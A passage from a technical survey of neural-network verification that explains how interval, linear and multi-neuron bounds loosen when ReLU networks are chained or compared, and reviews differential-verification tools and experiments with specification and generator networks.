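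[−1, 2^(k+1) − 1].

After ten copies the upper bound is 2,047, and the true maximum is still 1.

All of this error arises inside the copies, between each copy's two ReLUs and the sum. The boundaries between copies add none, because each copy passes on a single number whose possible values fill an interval, which interval bounds can describe exactly. If the verifier computed each copy's exact range and passed on only that range, the answer would be [−1, 1] every time.

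With a less sensitive network, the overshoot can shrink from copy to copy. H(x) = (ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x))/2 − 1/2 has the same two ReLUs but a sensitivity of 1/2. Starting from [−1, 1] again, interval arithmetic overshoots by 1/2 after one copy, 1/4 after two and 1/8 after three. From the third copy on, the bounds rule out positive inputs, so both ReLUs are stable and no new error arises, while the existing error halves with each copy.

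Real networks in series can be far more sensitive than T, because many inputs can push one neuron in the same direction. The 784-pixel neuron described earlier has a sensitivity of about 39, so it can magnify any overshoot in an image generator's interface bounds by a factor of about 39. If the generator's last layer clips every pixel to between 0 and 1, the overshoot can't exceed 1 per pixel, but bounds that wide are almost useless for verifying the classifier.

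### Carrying linear bounds through the chain

Linear bounds on the chain of T's remain exact at any length. In the first copy, the triangle's upper edges add up to 1 as before, so T(x) ≤ 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, and the lower lines give T(x) ≥ −1. The next copy therefore has the same input range as the first, and the same argument applies to every later copy.

This precision takes more time to compute. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, note that carrying bounds back to the input takes time quadratic in the number of layers, because the ReLUs in every layer need their own bounds, and computing those requires a pass back to the input. Bounding k equally deep networks as one chain therefore takes about k times as long as bounding them separately.

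The result also depends on the slope of the line below each unstable ReLU. Take

y = |x| − ReLU(2|x| − 1), with x between −1 and 1.

Let network A compute t = |x| and network B compute y = t − ReLU(2t − 1). Linear bounds give the exact range [0, 1] for t, and because t is a single number, passing this range to B loses no information. As t increases from 0 to 1, y rises to its true maximum of 1/2 and then falls back to 0.

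B's ReLU has a negative weight, so the upper bound on y uses the line below that ReLU, α(2t − 1):

y ≤ t − α(2t − 1) = (1 − 2α)t + α.

The right-hand side is t when α = 0 and 1 − t when α = 1, and the bound is 1 in both cases. For α between 0 and 1, the bound is the larger of α and 1 − α, so the best choice is α = 1/2, where the t terms cancel and the bound equals the true value, 1/2. Gradient steps move α toward 1/2 from either side. Solving a triangle relaxation as a linear program gives the same bound without tuning α.

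*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes DeepPoly as mathematically identical to CROWN. DeepPoly typically picks a slope of 0 or 1 from the ReLU's own bounds, and here the two choices are equally bad. No rule based on the ReLU alone is best for every purpose, since the best slope depends on the quantity being bounded. For a lower bound on the output of ReLU(2t − 1) by itself, the best slope is 0. When networks run in series, a verifier that bounds the whole chain can tune A's slopes for the final property. If it bounds A alone, it has to tune them for A's separate outputs, without accounting for how B combines them.

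### Loose bounds make more ReLUs unstable

The recurrence treats the new relaxation error r as fixed, but r depends on the error that enters the network. Suppose a ReLU in B has an input whose true range is [0.5, 2.5]. The ReLU is always active and adds no relaxation error. If the inherited error moves each bound outward by 0.4, the computed range is [0.1, 2.9] and the ReLU is still stable. If it moves each bound outward by 1, the range is [−0.5, 3.5] and the ReLU counts as unstable. Its triangle relaxation then allows an error of up to 0.5 × 3.5/4, or about 0.44, which passes to the next layer along with the inherited error.

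The relaxation also gets looser for ReLUs that were already unstable, because their triangles grow. If the bounds are symmetric around zero, widening each side by e adds e/2 to the error at z = 0. If r grows by q for each unit of incoming error, the multiplier in the recurrence rises from s to s + q. With s = 0.8 and q = 0.3, the computed bounds can widen by 10% per network, even though each network shrinks differences between its inputs.

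The number of false cases to search grows quickly with the inherited error. Suppose B has 100 always-active ReLUs whose true minimum inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2. If the estimated minimums are too low by 0.1, about 5 of the ReLUs look unstable. If they are too low by 0.5, about 25 do, and the worst-case number of sign patterns rises from 32 to about 34 million. Salman and colleagues name this recursion as one of the main sources of looseness and expect it to be a problem for very deep and recurrent networks.

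Carrying linear bounds back to the input doesn't remove the feedback, because every triangle still needs a lower and an upper bound from somewhere. A verifier might save time by taking those ranges from interval arithmetic and using linear bounds only for the final output. For the second copy of T, interval arithmetic gives an input range of [−1, 3]. Writing v for that input, the upper edges of the triangles are

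ReLU(v) ≤ 3(v + 1)/4 and ReLU(−v) ≤ (3 − v)/4.

They add up to (v + 3)/2, so the second copy's output is at most v + 2. The linear bound on the first copy is v ≤ 1, so the second copy's output is at most 3. This is tighter than the bound of 7 from interval arithmetic alone, but the true maximum is 1, which linear bounds give when the ranges are accurate.

| Copies of T | True maximum | Intervals throughout | Linear bounds, interval ranges for the ReLUs | Linear bounds throughout |
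|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 15 | 7 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2,047 | 1,023 | 1 |

So cheap ranges in the middle of the chain bring back the geometric growth, only one copy later.

### What interval arithmetic can't prove

Designing networks to suit interval arithmetic can avoid this looseness only up to a point. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) consider a network that must output a positive number at 0 and a negative number at −2 and 2. It must keep the right sign within any distance less than 1 of each point, and interval arithmetic must be able to prove that it does. They show that no ReLU network of any size or shape can meet these requirements.

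The function 1 − |x| has the right signs, but the network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which computes it, has the problem seen earlier. Within a distance d of 0, interval arithmetic lets both ReLUs reach d at once, so it guarantees only an output of at least 1 − 2d, which is positive only when d is below 1/2. Other networks for the task may do better, but for every one of them, interval arithmetic fails on some box strictly between −1 and 1. The output must be 0 at −1 and at 1 because its sign changes there. Mirman and colleagues prove that whenever a network gives two different inputs the same output, some box strictly between those inputs has an interval range that includes that output. For this task the range includes 0, so the verifier can't prove that the output is positive on that box.

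One construction step in their proof feeds one network into another, so the theorem covers networks in series. But the theorem concerns proofs that reach up to the decision boundary, and it leaves open whether some network could be proved correct within a distance of, say, 0.9. It also gives no rate at which bounds loosen along a chain.

The limit is stronger for networks with one hidden layer. Given ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, spaced two units apart with alternating signs, interval analysis cannot prove that any such network has the right sign within distance α of every point. When α is 1/2, nine points are enough for the proof to fail, even though one-hidden-layer networks with the right signs exist for any number of points.

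*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives a rate for a simpler kind of network, with linear layers and no ReLUs. It defines tightness as the exact width of an output's range divided by the width from layer-by-layer intervals, so 1 is perfect and 0.01 means the bounds are a hundred times too wide. With weight matrices W₁ to W_L, the exact widths come from |W_L × … × W₁| and the interval widths from |W_L| × … × |W₁|, where the bars denote the absolute value of each entry. Interval arithmetic takes absolute values before multiplying, so positive and negative contributions can't cancel.

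Interval arithmetic can give exact bounds for two networks separately but loose bounds when one feeds the other. For example, let A map x to (x, −x) and let B add its two inputs. Interval arithmetic is exact for each network alone. When A feeds B, the output is always 0, but for x in [−1, 1] interval arithmetic computes the range [−2, 2].

Connecting two networks in series makes one deeper network, and interval bounds can loosen quickly with depth. For random weights drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, a two-layer network with d neurons in the middle has a tightness of about √(π/(2d)), or 0.056 for 500 neurons. With L layers, tightness is at most the two-layer value raised to the power L/2, rounded down, so each extra pair of layers multiplies this limit by the two-layer value. At six layers of that width, tightness is below 0.0002, which means the intervals are on average more than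 5,000 times too wide. Mao and colleagues measured the same exponential decline with depth in random ReLU networks.

Training can greatly change how tight the bounds are. One study used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, to compare training against interval bounds with ordinary adversarial training, which uses perturbed images found by an attack. With perturbations of up to 2/255 per pixel value, tightness was 0.80 for interval training and 0.001 for adversarial training. With perturbations of up to 8/255, it was 0.98 and 0.007. But interval training gave much lower accuracy on unperturbed images, at 63% against 81% for the smaller perturbation limit and 42% against 69% for the larger.

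This is a bad tradeoff for a specification network, since a proof that relies on a stop-sign detector is less useful if the detector misses stop signs. The measurements are also for perturbations so small that no ReLU changes sign, while queries with specification networks usually cover much wider regions. As the tiny case shows, training each network separately to have tight bounds wouldn't guarantee tight bounds for the chain.

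### The barrier for single-neuron relaxations

Better relaxations also have limits. Salman and colleagues studied methods that relax each activation function separately, using only a lower and an upper bound on its input. For ReLU networks, the best convex relaxation of this kind is the triangle. They proved that a large family of methods, including several that work on the dual form of the problem, can't produce a tighter bound than a linear-programming solver gets from these triangles. They call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

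To test whether the barrier matters in practice, they computed the best triangle bound on a cluster of 1,000 machines, which took more than 22 CPU-years. In one test, each pixel could change by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the network was a normally trained digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. An attack made the classifier fail on 20% of test images. A fast bounding method proved only that it fails on at most 76%, and the best triangle bound lowered this to 66%. A complete solver with an hour per image reached 49%, so most of the looseness remained even with the best bound of this type. For a network trained to suit such bounds, with changes of up to 0.1, the true figure was 14.5% and the best triangle bound gave 17.2%.

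A chain of ReLU networks is itself a ReLU network, so the convex relaxation barrier applies to it. A verifier that keeps only a separate interval for each value passed between networks can only loosen the bounds further. The barrier doesn't determine how fast the gap between the computed and true bounds grows with each added network. It also doesn't limit branch and bound, which removes the triangle relaxations by splitting ReLUs into their linear cases.

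Baader and colleagues asked how much a better-designed network could help. They allowed any finite ReLU network that computes a given function, and asked whether some version has exact bounds on every input box. For the maximum of two numbers, the answer with triangle relaxations is no. The obvious network is max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y). With both inputs between 0 and 1, the triangle gives

max(x, y) ≤ y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2,

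which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, whereas the true maximum is 1. More layers or cleverer weights can reduce the error but can't remove it on all boxes.

This function appears in stacked queries wherever a verifier encodes logical connectives as extra network layers. Each of these layers can therefore loosen the bounds, even if the networks beneath it have exact ones. But exactness on every box is a strict standard, and here a single split on the sign of x − y restores it.

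For functions of one input, Baader and colleagues show that suitable networks can have exact triangle bounds for any piecewise linear function that is convex, and exact interval bounds for any that is monotone. This explains why linear bounds worked well on the chain of T's. Each T is a convex function of one number and passes on one number, so the triangle bounds are exact within each copy and there are no relationships between outputs to lose. A generator that passes hundreds of pixels to a classifier has neither advantage.

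A verifier can also get past the barrier while relaxing one ReLU at a time, if it considers all of that ReLU's inputs together. In the example, ReLU(x − y) is at most x and at most 1 − y. Adding y to both sides of the second bound gives max(x, y) ≤ 1, which is exact. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents a stronger single-neuron relaxation built on such inequalities. In its experiments, a fast propagation method that used them did better than the strongest possible method within the barrier.

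### Relaxing several neurons together

A verifier could go further and relax a whole layer at once, keeping every linear relationship between the layer's neurons. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that the bounds can still be loose, and their key lemma applies directly to networks in series. If network A feeds network B and the verifier computes the tightest possible convex relaxation of each layer, its bounds on B's output can't be tighter than B's true range over the smallest convex set that contains A's outputs.

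In the example with the L-shaped set of outputs, that convex set is the triangle, which contains the point (1/2, 1/2) even though A can never output it. When B computes the smaller of a and b, the true value is always 0, but no layer-by-layer convex relaxation can prove an upper bound below 1/2. Carrying bounds back to x doesn't help, because constraints from B's layers never remove a point from the relaxed set of A's outputs.

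Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1. The first part of the network outputs a pair (u₁, u₂) that lies either in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) or on one of two spikes that extend along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The second part computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 for all these outputs. But any convex set that contains the outputs also contains (1, 1), the midpoint between the tips of the spikes, where the value is 0. Multiplying the last layer's weights by a large enough constant makes this gap arbitrarily large.

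Relaxing several layers together doesn't remove the problem unless the relaxation covers the whole network. If it covers only a fixed share of the layers at a time, even 99%, some network still has an arbitrarily large error. The proof takes a chain like the one above and inserts identity layers between its two parts until no single constraint can involve both. The relaxation may then be exact for each part and still fail for the chain. A verifier that analyses A and B perfectly but passes only a convex set between them can fail in the same way.

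These results show what can happen with networks built to make the bounds fail. The bounds for a particular generator and classifier may loosen very little. One of the two ways Mao and colleagues describe to recover exact bounds is to rewrite the network, but their construction adds layers that clip the output to its exact minimum and maximum, so it requires already knowing the bounds the verifier is meant to compute.

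The practical fix is to split the input region until every layer's outputs form a convex set on each piece. For the L shape, one cut at x = 0 is enough, since each half of the region gives a single straight segment. The tightest layer-wise relaxation provably never needs more pieces in the worst case than a single-neuron relaxation, and in one example it needs exponentially fewer. Whether this saves time depends on how much longer each piece takes to bound.

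The shape of the region passed between networks also affects how loose the bounds are. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) compares bound propagation with a relaxation based on semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation that needs more computation but can link many neurons at once. For a layer of n ReLUs whose inputs lie in a ball around zero, the semidefinite relaxation can tighten the bounds by a factor of up to √n. For a box, bound propagation already finds the tightest linear relaxation. With 100 outputs at the interface, the gain would be at most a factor of ten, and only if the verifier has a bound that keeps A's outputs within such a ball. A verifier that passes on only a box loses that information.

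Joint relaxations take a lot of computation, so Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute joint constraints for only two or three neurons in one layer, chosen by a score like those used to decide which ReLU to split. In their small worked example, DeepPoly bounds the output between −0.15 and 40.1, which is too loose to prove that the output is never negative. Adding joint constraints on two ReLUs in the second hidden layer proves this by narrowing the range to between 0.1 and 26.1.

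They added the method to Marabou and ran it once at the start of each query, before any splitting. On 344 local robustness queries for digit classifiers, some with activation functions other than ReLU, Marabou solved 301 with the method and 202 without it. A version that computed joint constraints for nearly all neurons solved only 94, because computing them took so long. The gains varied a lot between networks. The number solved rose from 33 to 98 out of 100 on a network labelled 8 × 100, but only from 26 to 29 out of 36 on one labelled 14 × 28.

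All of these queries involved a single network. In a chain, the outputs of A would be obvious candidates for joint relaxation, since a box there discards every relationship between them. But two or three neurons are a small part of an interface with hundreds of pixels, and the theorem on convex sets still limits how much joint constraints within one layer can tighten the bounds without splitting.

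## How bounds loosen when networks share an input

When two networks, f and g, read the same input, looseness comes from comparing their outputs, rather than from errors passing from one network to the next as they do in series. A verifier that bounds f and g separately gets one range for each and has to allow every pair of values from the two ranges, even pairs that no single input can produce.

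*ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) gives a simple example. For the same input x between −1 and 1, one network computes 2x and the other 2.1x. Their outputs differ by 0.1x, so the magnitude of the difference never exceeds 0.1. Bounding each network separately gives the ranges [−2, 2] and [−2.1, 2.1], which only limit the difference to between −4.1 and 4.1. A verifier that writes both outputs as formulas in x gets the exact bound.

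That stops working once each network has a ReLU. For x in [−1, 1], the difference ReLU(2.1x) − ReLU(2x) lies between 0 and 0.1. Bounding each network separately gives [−2, 2.1]. Triangle relaxations that share x give [−1, 1.05], which is half as wide but still about twenty times as wide as the true range.

There are two losses here. Write U(x) for the highest output that f's relaxation allows at x, and L(x) for the lowest output that g's relaxation allows there. Separate bounds limit f − g to

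(largest U anywhere) − (smallest L anywhere),

while a joint encoding limits it to

the largest value of U(x) − L(x) at any single x.

The joint limit is never looser, but it still includes both networks' relaxation errors at that x, and these add up even when f and g are the same function.

### Subtracting |x| from |x|

Let f and g both compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1], each with its own two ReLUs. The true difference f(x) − g(x) is 0 for every x in this interval.

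As before, the upper edges of each network's two triangles add up to 1, so at any x, f can be anything from |x| to 1, and so can g. At x = 0 the relaxation therefore allows f = 1 with g = 0, or the reverse, and the best bound on f − g is [−1, 1]. Bounding each network separately gives the same interval, because each output ranges over [0, 1], so sharing x does not tighten the bound here.

Splitting the input at x = 0 removes the looseness. Both networks output −x for x < 0 and x for x ≥ 0, so their difference is exactly 0 in each half. This gives two subproblems, although the four unstable ReLUs have 16 nominal sign patterns.

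In a larger network, the ReLUs switch on and off at many different places in the input region, so one split can't fix the state of them all. Paulsen, Wang and Wang merged two identical networks into one with a shared input and tried to prove with existing verifiers that the outputs agree. DeepPoly couldn't prove this, and ReluVal, an interval-based verifier that splits inputs, timed out after several hours.

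### Tracking the difference neuron by neuron

Their own tool, ReluDiff, did it in less than a second. It pairs each neuron in one network with the neuron in the same position in the other and bounds the difference between them layer by layer.

Let n and n′ be the values of two matched neurons, and d = n′ − n. If w and w′ are the weights on their outgoing connections, the difference that reaches the next layer is the sum, over all such pairs, of

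w′ × d + (w′ − w) × n.

The first term rescales the old difference, and the second adds the difference that the change in weights creates. At a ReLU, the tool bounds ReLU(n + d) − ReLU(n), which always lies between 0 and d, so a ReLU never enlarges a difference. In the |x| example, d starts at 0 and the weights are equal, so d stays at 0 and the proof needs no split, even though all four ReLUs are unstable.

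In a larger test, Paulsen and colleagues paired each of 49 networks with a copy whose weights were cut from 32 bits to 16. With 30 minutes per query, ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties. Given the merged pairs, ReluVal proved 413 and DeepPoly 322. On one group of 42 ACAS Xu queries, ReluVal had to check more than 66 million subregions, and ReluDiff about 66,000.

ReluDiff often replaces the difference after an unstable ReLU by two constants, which discards its dependence on the input. Paulsen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, keep that dependence. If d lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

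l(u − d)/(u − l) ≤ ReLU(n + d) − ReLU(n) ≤ u(d − l)/(u − l).

The upper limit is the top edge of the usual triangle, with d in place of z. NeuroDiff also gives some of these differences their own variables, so that errors from one ReLU can partly cancel in later layers. The paper compares the methods on a small network with two inputs and a copy with rounded weights:

| Method | Bounds on the output difference |
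|---|---|
| Linear bounds for each network, then subtraction | [−21.83, 21.12] |
| ReluDiff | [−3.11, 2.56] |
| Sloped bounds on the differences | [−1.97, 1.42] |
| Sloped bounds and extra variables | [−1.65, 1.18] |

The method in the first row already uses the shared input, because both networks' bounds are linear functions of the same x₁ and x₂. Its lower bound on the difference is −1.65x₁ + 1.9x₂ − 14.73. Most of the looseness is in the constant, which comes from the relaxed ReLUs, so cancelling the x terms can't remove it.

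On a digit classifier with 4,096 hidden neurons, where each pixel could change by 8 grey levels out of 255, one pass of an improved ReluDiff bounded the output difference by 3.80 on average. This bound fell to 2.39 with sloped bounds alone, 3.77 with extra variables alone, and 1.30 with both.

### A stronger opponent

ReluVal and DeepPoly are old tools, so beating them is weak evidence about current verifiers. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) compared their tool VeryDiff with alpha-beta-CROWN and Marabou in *Revisiting Differential Verification*. VeryDiff uses zonotopes, which represent each neuron's value as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise variables between −1 and 1. Each unstable ReLU adds a variable for its relaxation error. Two networks analysed side by side add unrelated variables, so their errors can't cancel when the verifier subtracts the outputs. To avoid this, VeryDiff keeps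 a third zonotope for the difference between the networks.

The queries asked whether a network and its pruned version, in some cases with further training, stay within a given tolerance of each other:

| Tool | ACAS Xu: proved | ACAS Xu: counterexamples | MNIST: proved | MNIST: counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
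| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |

On the ACAS Xu queries that both tools solved, VeryDiff was typically 15 times as fast as alpha-beta-CROWN. The clearest evidence that difference tracking helps comes from the MNIST queries, where VeryDiff proved about fifteen times as many properties as it did with the third zonotope, which tracks the differences, switched off. Alpha-beta-CROWN doesn't track differences either, but it did far better than this reduced version of VeryDiff, so tighter general bounds and better splitting can recover part of the loss. It also found more counterexamples on MNIST, which Teuber and colleagues attribute to its attack methods.

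Difference tracking doesn't help with every property. Suppose the verifier must prove that both networks always choose the same class, and it has shown that the lead of one class over another differs between the networks by at most 1. If the class is barely ahead in the first network, its lead in the second could be close to −1, so the proof fails. The bound becomes useful if the property covers only inputs on which the first network is confident. Confidence of at least p in a class implies a lead of at least ln(p/(1 − p)) over every other class. This is 2.2 for 90% confidence and 4.6 for 99%, so a difference of 1 can't reverse the lead in either case.

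Teuber and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments. Tracking differences slowed down proofs that two networks always choose the same class. With the confidence condition, VeryDiff proved 77 queries on networks that classify particle jets at CERN, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 18.

### Two copies with nearby inputs

Global robustness compares two runs of one network on inputs that are close but not equal, so the difference between the runs starts small rather than at zero. The ordinary joint encoding links the two copies of the network only at their inputs and outputs. Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022) call this the basic encoding in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*. Their interleaved encoding adds a variable for the difference at every hidden neuron and relaxes it with the same sloped bounds as NeuroDiff.

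In their worked example, two inputs range over [−1, 1] and each may change by 0.1. The network computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₂), h₂ = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + x₂), output = ReLU(h₁ − h₂).

The output can actually change by at most 0.2. Suppose the verifier solves the first layer exactly and passes only ranges to the second. In the basic encoding, these ranges are 0 to 1.5 for h₁ and h₂ in both copies, so the verifier can only bound the output change at 1.5. In the interleaved encoding, it also passes on a limit of 0.15 on the change in each hidden value, which lowers the bound to 0.3.

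Relaxing the whole network at once gives 0.275 with the interleaved encoding and about 1.34 with the basic one. (The paper prints a range of [−2.85, 1.5] for the basic encoding, but −2.85 can't be right, since the same relaxation keeps both outputs between 0 and 1.44.)

With this encoding, Wang, Huang and Zhu bounded the global robustness of networks with more than 5,000 neurons in five hours. Exact methods couldn't handle networks with more than 64 neurons in a day. The comparison is uneven because an upper limit on the output change is easier to compute than the exact maximum.

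### What a second copy costs

Doubling a network squares the nominal number of sign patterns, and a global robustness query must also cover a whole input domain instead of the area around one image. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber et al., 2026) reports that verification in practice handles thousands of neurons for local robustness but only tens for global robustness. The paper compares its method with an earlier one that runs Marabou on two joined copies of the network, whose published tests went up to 15 ReLUs.

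Their tool, TwoSafe, extends VeryDiff to pairs of different inputs. For inputs between 0 and 1 that differ by at most 0.1, it writes

x = 0.5 + 0.45s + 0.05p and y = 0.5 + 0.45s + 0.05q,

with s, p and q each between −1 and 1. The shared variable s keeps the copies together, while p and q let them differ. Splitting also needs care. If the verifier cut both inputs' ranges at 0.5 and kept only matching halves, it would miss the pair x = 0.48, y = 0.52. TwoSafe splits s, p or q instead, which leaves the pieces slightly overlapping.

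The property requires two inputs at most ε apart to get the same class whenever the network's confidence on the first exceeds a threshold. A weaker, symmetric version applies only when confidence on both inputs exceeds the threshold. With ε = 0.001 and a two-hour limit, TwoSafe proved the first version for an activity-recognition network with 561 inputs and 500 ReLUs in under three seconds without any splits, while the Marabou-based method ran out of memory.

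Proofs took far longer on a smaller but deeper ACAS Xu network with six layers of 50 ReLUs. The proof took 182 seconds for a confidence threshold of 99% and 6,742 seconds for 70%, and TwoSafe timed out at 60%. For the symmetric version, the number of splits rose from 2,838 at 99% to 168,798 at 60%. The ReLU count alone is therefore a poor guide to how much work a second copy adds for the solver. The activity-recognition network also benefited from training that penalised large weights.

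Strict conditions make proofs easier partly because fewer inputs meet them. Athavale and colleagues found inputs that reach the required confidence for every network except the ACAS Xu one, so the ACAS Xu proofs may not cover any inputs.

Fairness properties also involve two copies of a network, comparing, for example, two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute such as sex. That attribute may change by its full range, so the difference between the copies may not be small at the input, and tracking it may help less than it does for global robustness. Some fairness tools give only a partial answer. According to Athavale and colleagues, FairQuant divides the input space into parts and reports what share of them it can prove fair.

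Monotonicity means that raising one input never lowers the output. This property also relates two runs of a network, but the verifier can often check it without a second copy. A ReLU network is continuous and piecewise linear, so the verifier only needs to show that the slope in that input is never negative. ReluDiff computes ranges for such slopes when it chooses where to split. In one of the paper's small examples, the slopes of the first network are exactly 1.1 for x₁ and between −0.5 and 0 for x₂, which proves that the output rises with x₁ and never rises with x₂.

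### Networks that don't match

Difference tracking depends on pairing neurons sensibly across the networks. ReluDiff, NeuroDiff and VeryDiff all need networks with the same number of layers. VeryDiff can pad a narrower layer with zeros, but Teuber and colleagues warn that its advantage may shrink as the networks' weights differ more.

The order of the neurons also affects the bounds. In the example with two |x| networks, listing g's neurons in the opposite order pairs ReLU(x) in f with ReLU(−x) in g. The inputs of the first pair now differ by −2x and those of the second pair by 2x. The sloped bounds put the first output difference between −x − 1 and −x + 1, and the second between x − 1 and x + 1. Their sum lies in [−2, 2], which is twice as wide as the range from ordinary triangles, although g still computes the same function. A tool could reorder the neurons in this example, but a stop-sign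 detector and a controller usually have no corresponding neurons to reorder. None of the experiments above uses such a pair of networks.

Relational methods that combine whole outputs are a better fit. Suppose someone looks for a single perturbation that makes a classifier fail on several images at once. Two images might have safety margins of 0.5 + t and 0.5 − t, where t is between −1 and 1 and depends on the perturbation. Each margin can fall to −0.5, so bounding them separately can't rule out both images failing. But the margins always average 0.5, so they can't both be negative.

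With k images there are 2^k − 1 possible groups, or 1,023 for ten images. Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, therefore discard every image that an ordinary verifier can prove safe and use a greedy rule to choose a few groups from the rest. Teuber and colleagues point out that this method assumes all runs use the same network, but the averaging argument doesn't require this.

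It works for the one-pixel stop-sign query, where the detector is g(x) = ReLU(x), the controller is f(x) = ReLU(2x − 0.5), and the car brakes when f(x) > 0.25. Raise the detection threshold from 0.6 to 0.7. A counterexample would need both 0.7 − g ≤ 0 and f − 0.25 ≤ 0, so any weighted sum of the two, with positive weights, would be at most 0 as well. The relaxations give g ≤ (x + 1)/2 and f ≥ 2x − 0.5. With weights 0.8 and 0.2,

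0.8(0.7 − g) + 0.2(f − 0.25) ≥ 0.8(0.2 − 0.5x) + 0.2(2x − 0.75) = 0.01.

The x terms cancel, the sum is always positive, and the property holds without any split or matched neurons.

Here too, the relaxation is still loose when it uses the shared input. The car fails to brake only when x ≤ 0.375, so the property is true for every detection threshold above 0.375. Without splitting, the joint relaxation proves it only for thresholds above 0.6875, because it allows g to be as high as 0.6875 at x = 0.375. Separate bounds prove it only for thresholds above 1, and the detector's output never gets that high.

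## Measurements on properties that use specification networks

Xie and colleagues ran the first direct test of a verifier on queries with specification networks. Their Neuro-Symbolic Verifier is a modified version of Marabou that accepts several networks at once and tracks which variables belong to which network. They gave it 2,200 tasks on two image sets, MNIST handwritten digits and German traffic signs. It ran on a 1.8 GHz laptop processor, with a limit of 1,800 seconds per task.

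The tasks covered three properties. One of them, the detector property, is a simplified version of the stop-sign rule. It requires the classifier f to output class c whenever a detector g recognises c in an image.

The autoencoder property restricts the proof to realistic images. The autoencoder g is a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds images fairly well if they resemble its training data and badly otherwise, so a small rebuilding error suggests that the input is realistic. The property requires that if g(x) and x differ by at most ε in every pixel, and the classifier f assigns x to class c, then f's confidence in c exceeds δ. This confidence is c's score minus 1/n times the sum of the other scores, where n is the number of classes.

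The agreement property requires two networks, possibly of different design, to give the same scores to within ε.

| Property | Images | Hidden ReLUs in f | Hidden ReLUs in g | Total | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Digits, 28 × 28 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 50 | Counterexamples, one timeout |
| Autoencoder | Digits, 14 × 14 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 1,000 | Counterexamples |
| Agreement | Digits, 28 × 28 | 60 | 60 | 120 | 50 | Counterexamples |
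| Detector | Signs, 16 × 16 | 36 | 15 | 51 | 50 | Proofs |
| Autoencoder | Signs, 16 × 16 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 1,000 | Counterexamples |
| Agreement | Signs, 16 × 16 | 105 | 105 | 210 | 50 | Counterexamples |

The detector and agreement formulas also add the extra cases described earlier, up to 86 for agreement on the signs. The autoencoder property adds none, because every condition for a violation is a linear inequality.

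These networks are tiny, and Xie and colleagues also shrank many of the images "to keep the verification tractable". The smallest queries make up most of the total because Xie and colleagues tested the autoencoder property with ten values of ε and twenty of δ. A solver running a thousand linear programs per second, as assumed earlier, could check every sign pattern of 20 ReLUs in about 17 minutes, well within the time limit.

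### Why these results say little about proofs

Only 50 of the 2,200 tasks ended in a proof, and those proofs may be vacuous. In the conference version of the paper, Xie and colleagues suggest that the traffic-sign detectors never recognised their sign, probably because of the low resolution. If g never outputs "yes", the property is true whatever f does, and the verifier only has to show that g always outputs "no". That involves the 15 hidden ReLUs in g and none of the 36 in f, so all 50 proofs may have been single-network proofs. It's easy to end up with such a detector by accident, because one that always outputs "no" is right on most images when there are 43 classes of sign.

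We also can't tell from the counterexamples how much computation a proof would take. A verifier can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample, but it has to cover the whole search space to prove a property. Xie and colleagues did not train f to satisfy the properties, so violations were probably common and easy to find.

The paper also gives no single-network baseline for time. It reports a run of the confidence property without the autoencoder on ordinary Marabou, but only to compare the counterexamples, which looked like random noise without the autoencoder and resembled real digits with it. The missing baseline isn't a flaw in the study, since the paper states that absolute performance and scalability were not of interest. But the study shouldn't be cited as evidence that stacked queries are quick to prove.

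### Finding counterexamples with a generator in front

Another way to restrict a property to realistic inputs is to generate them with a decoder, the half of an autoencoder that turns a few numbers, called latent variables, into an image. *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (Toledo, Shriver and colleagues, 2021) puts a decoder in front of the network under verification. The verifier then searches over the latent variables, so it considers only images that the decoder can produce.

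The decoder in the main experiment had two latent variables, each between −3 and 3, and 24 hidden neurons. Most of the verifiers couldn't handle the sigmoid that keeps each pixel between 0 and 1, so the decoder used two nested ReLUs per pixel instead. A 28 × 28 image needs 1,568 of these ReLUs, which made the hidden neurons only a small part of the decoder.

The experiment covered 20 properties of a small clothing classifier. One property was that any image the classifier labels a sneaker gets a higher score for "sandal" than for "shirt". The seven tools tested were four attack methods, which can only find counterexamples, and three verifiers. Each tool ran five times per property, with and without the decoder, for up to an hour per run. The decoder had no major effect on how long any tool took to find a counterexample.

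A larger test used a drone controller with more than 475,000 neurons. An attack took a median of 321 seconds on the controller alone, 146 seconds with one generator in front and 259 seconds with another. The differences weren't statistically significant.

This compares results with and without the added network, but only for counterexamples. An attack runs the networks and follows gradients, so it never has to bound the added neurons or split on them. The generators also reduced the drone search from 40,000 pixels to 512 latent variables.

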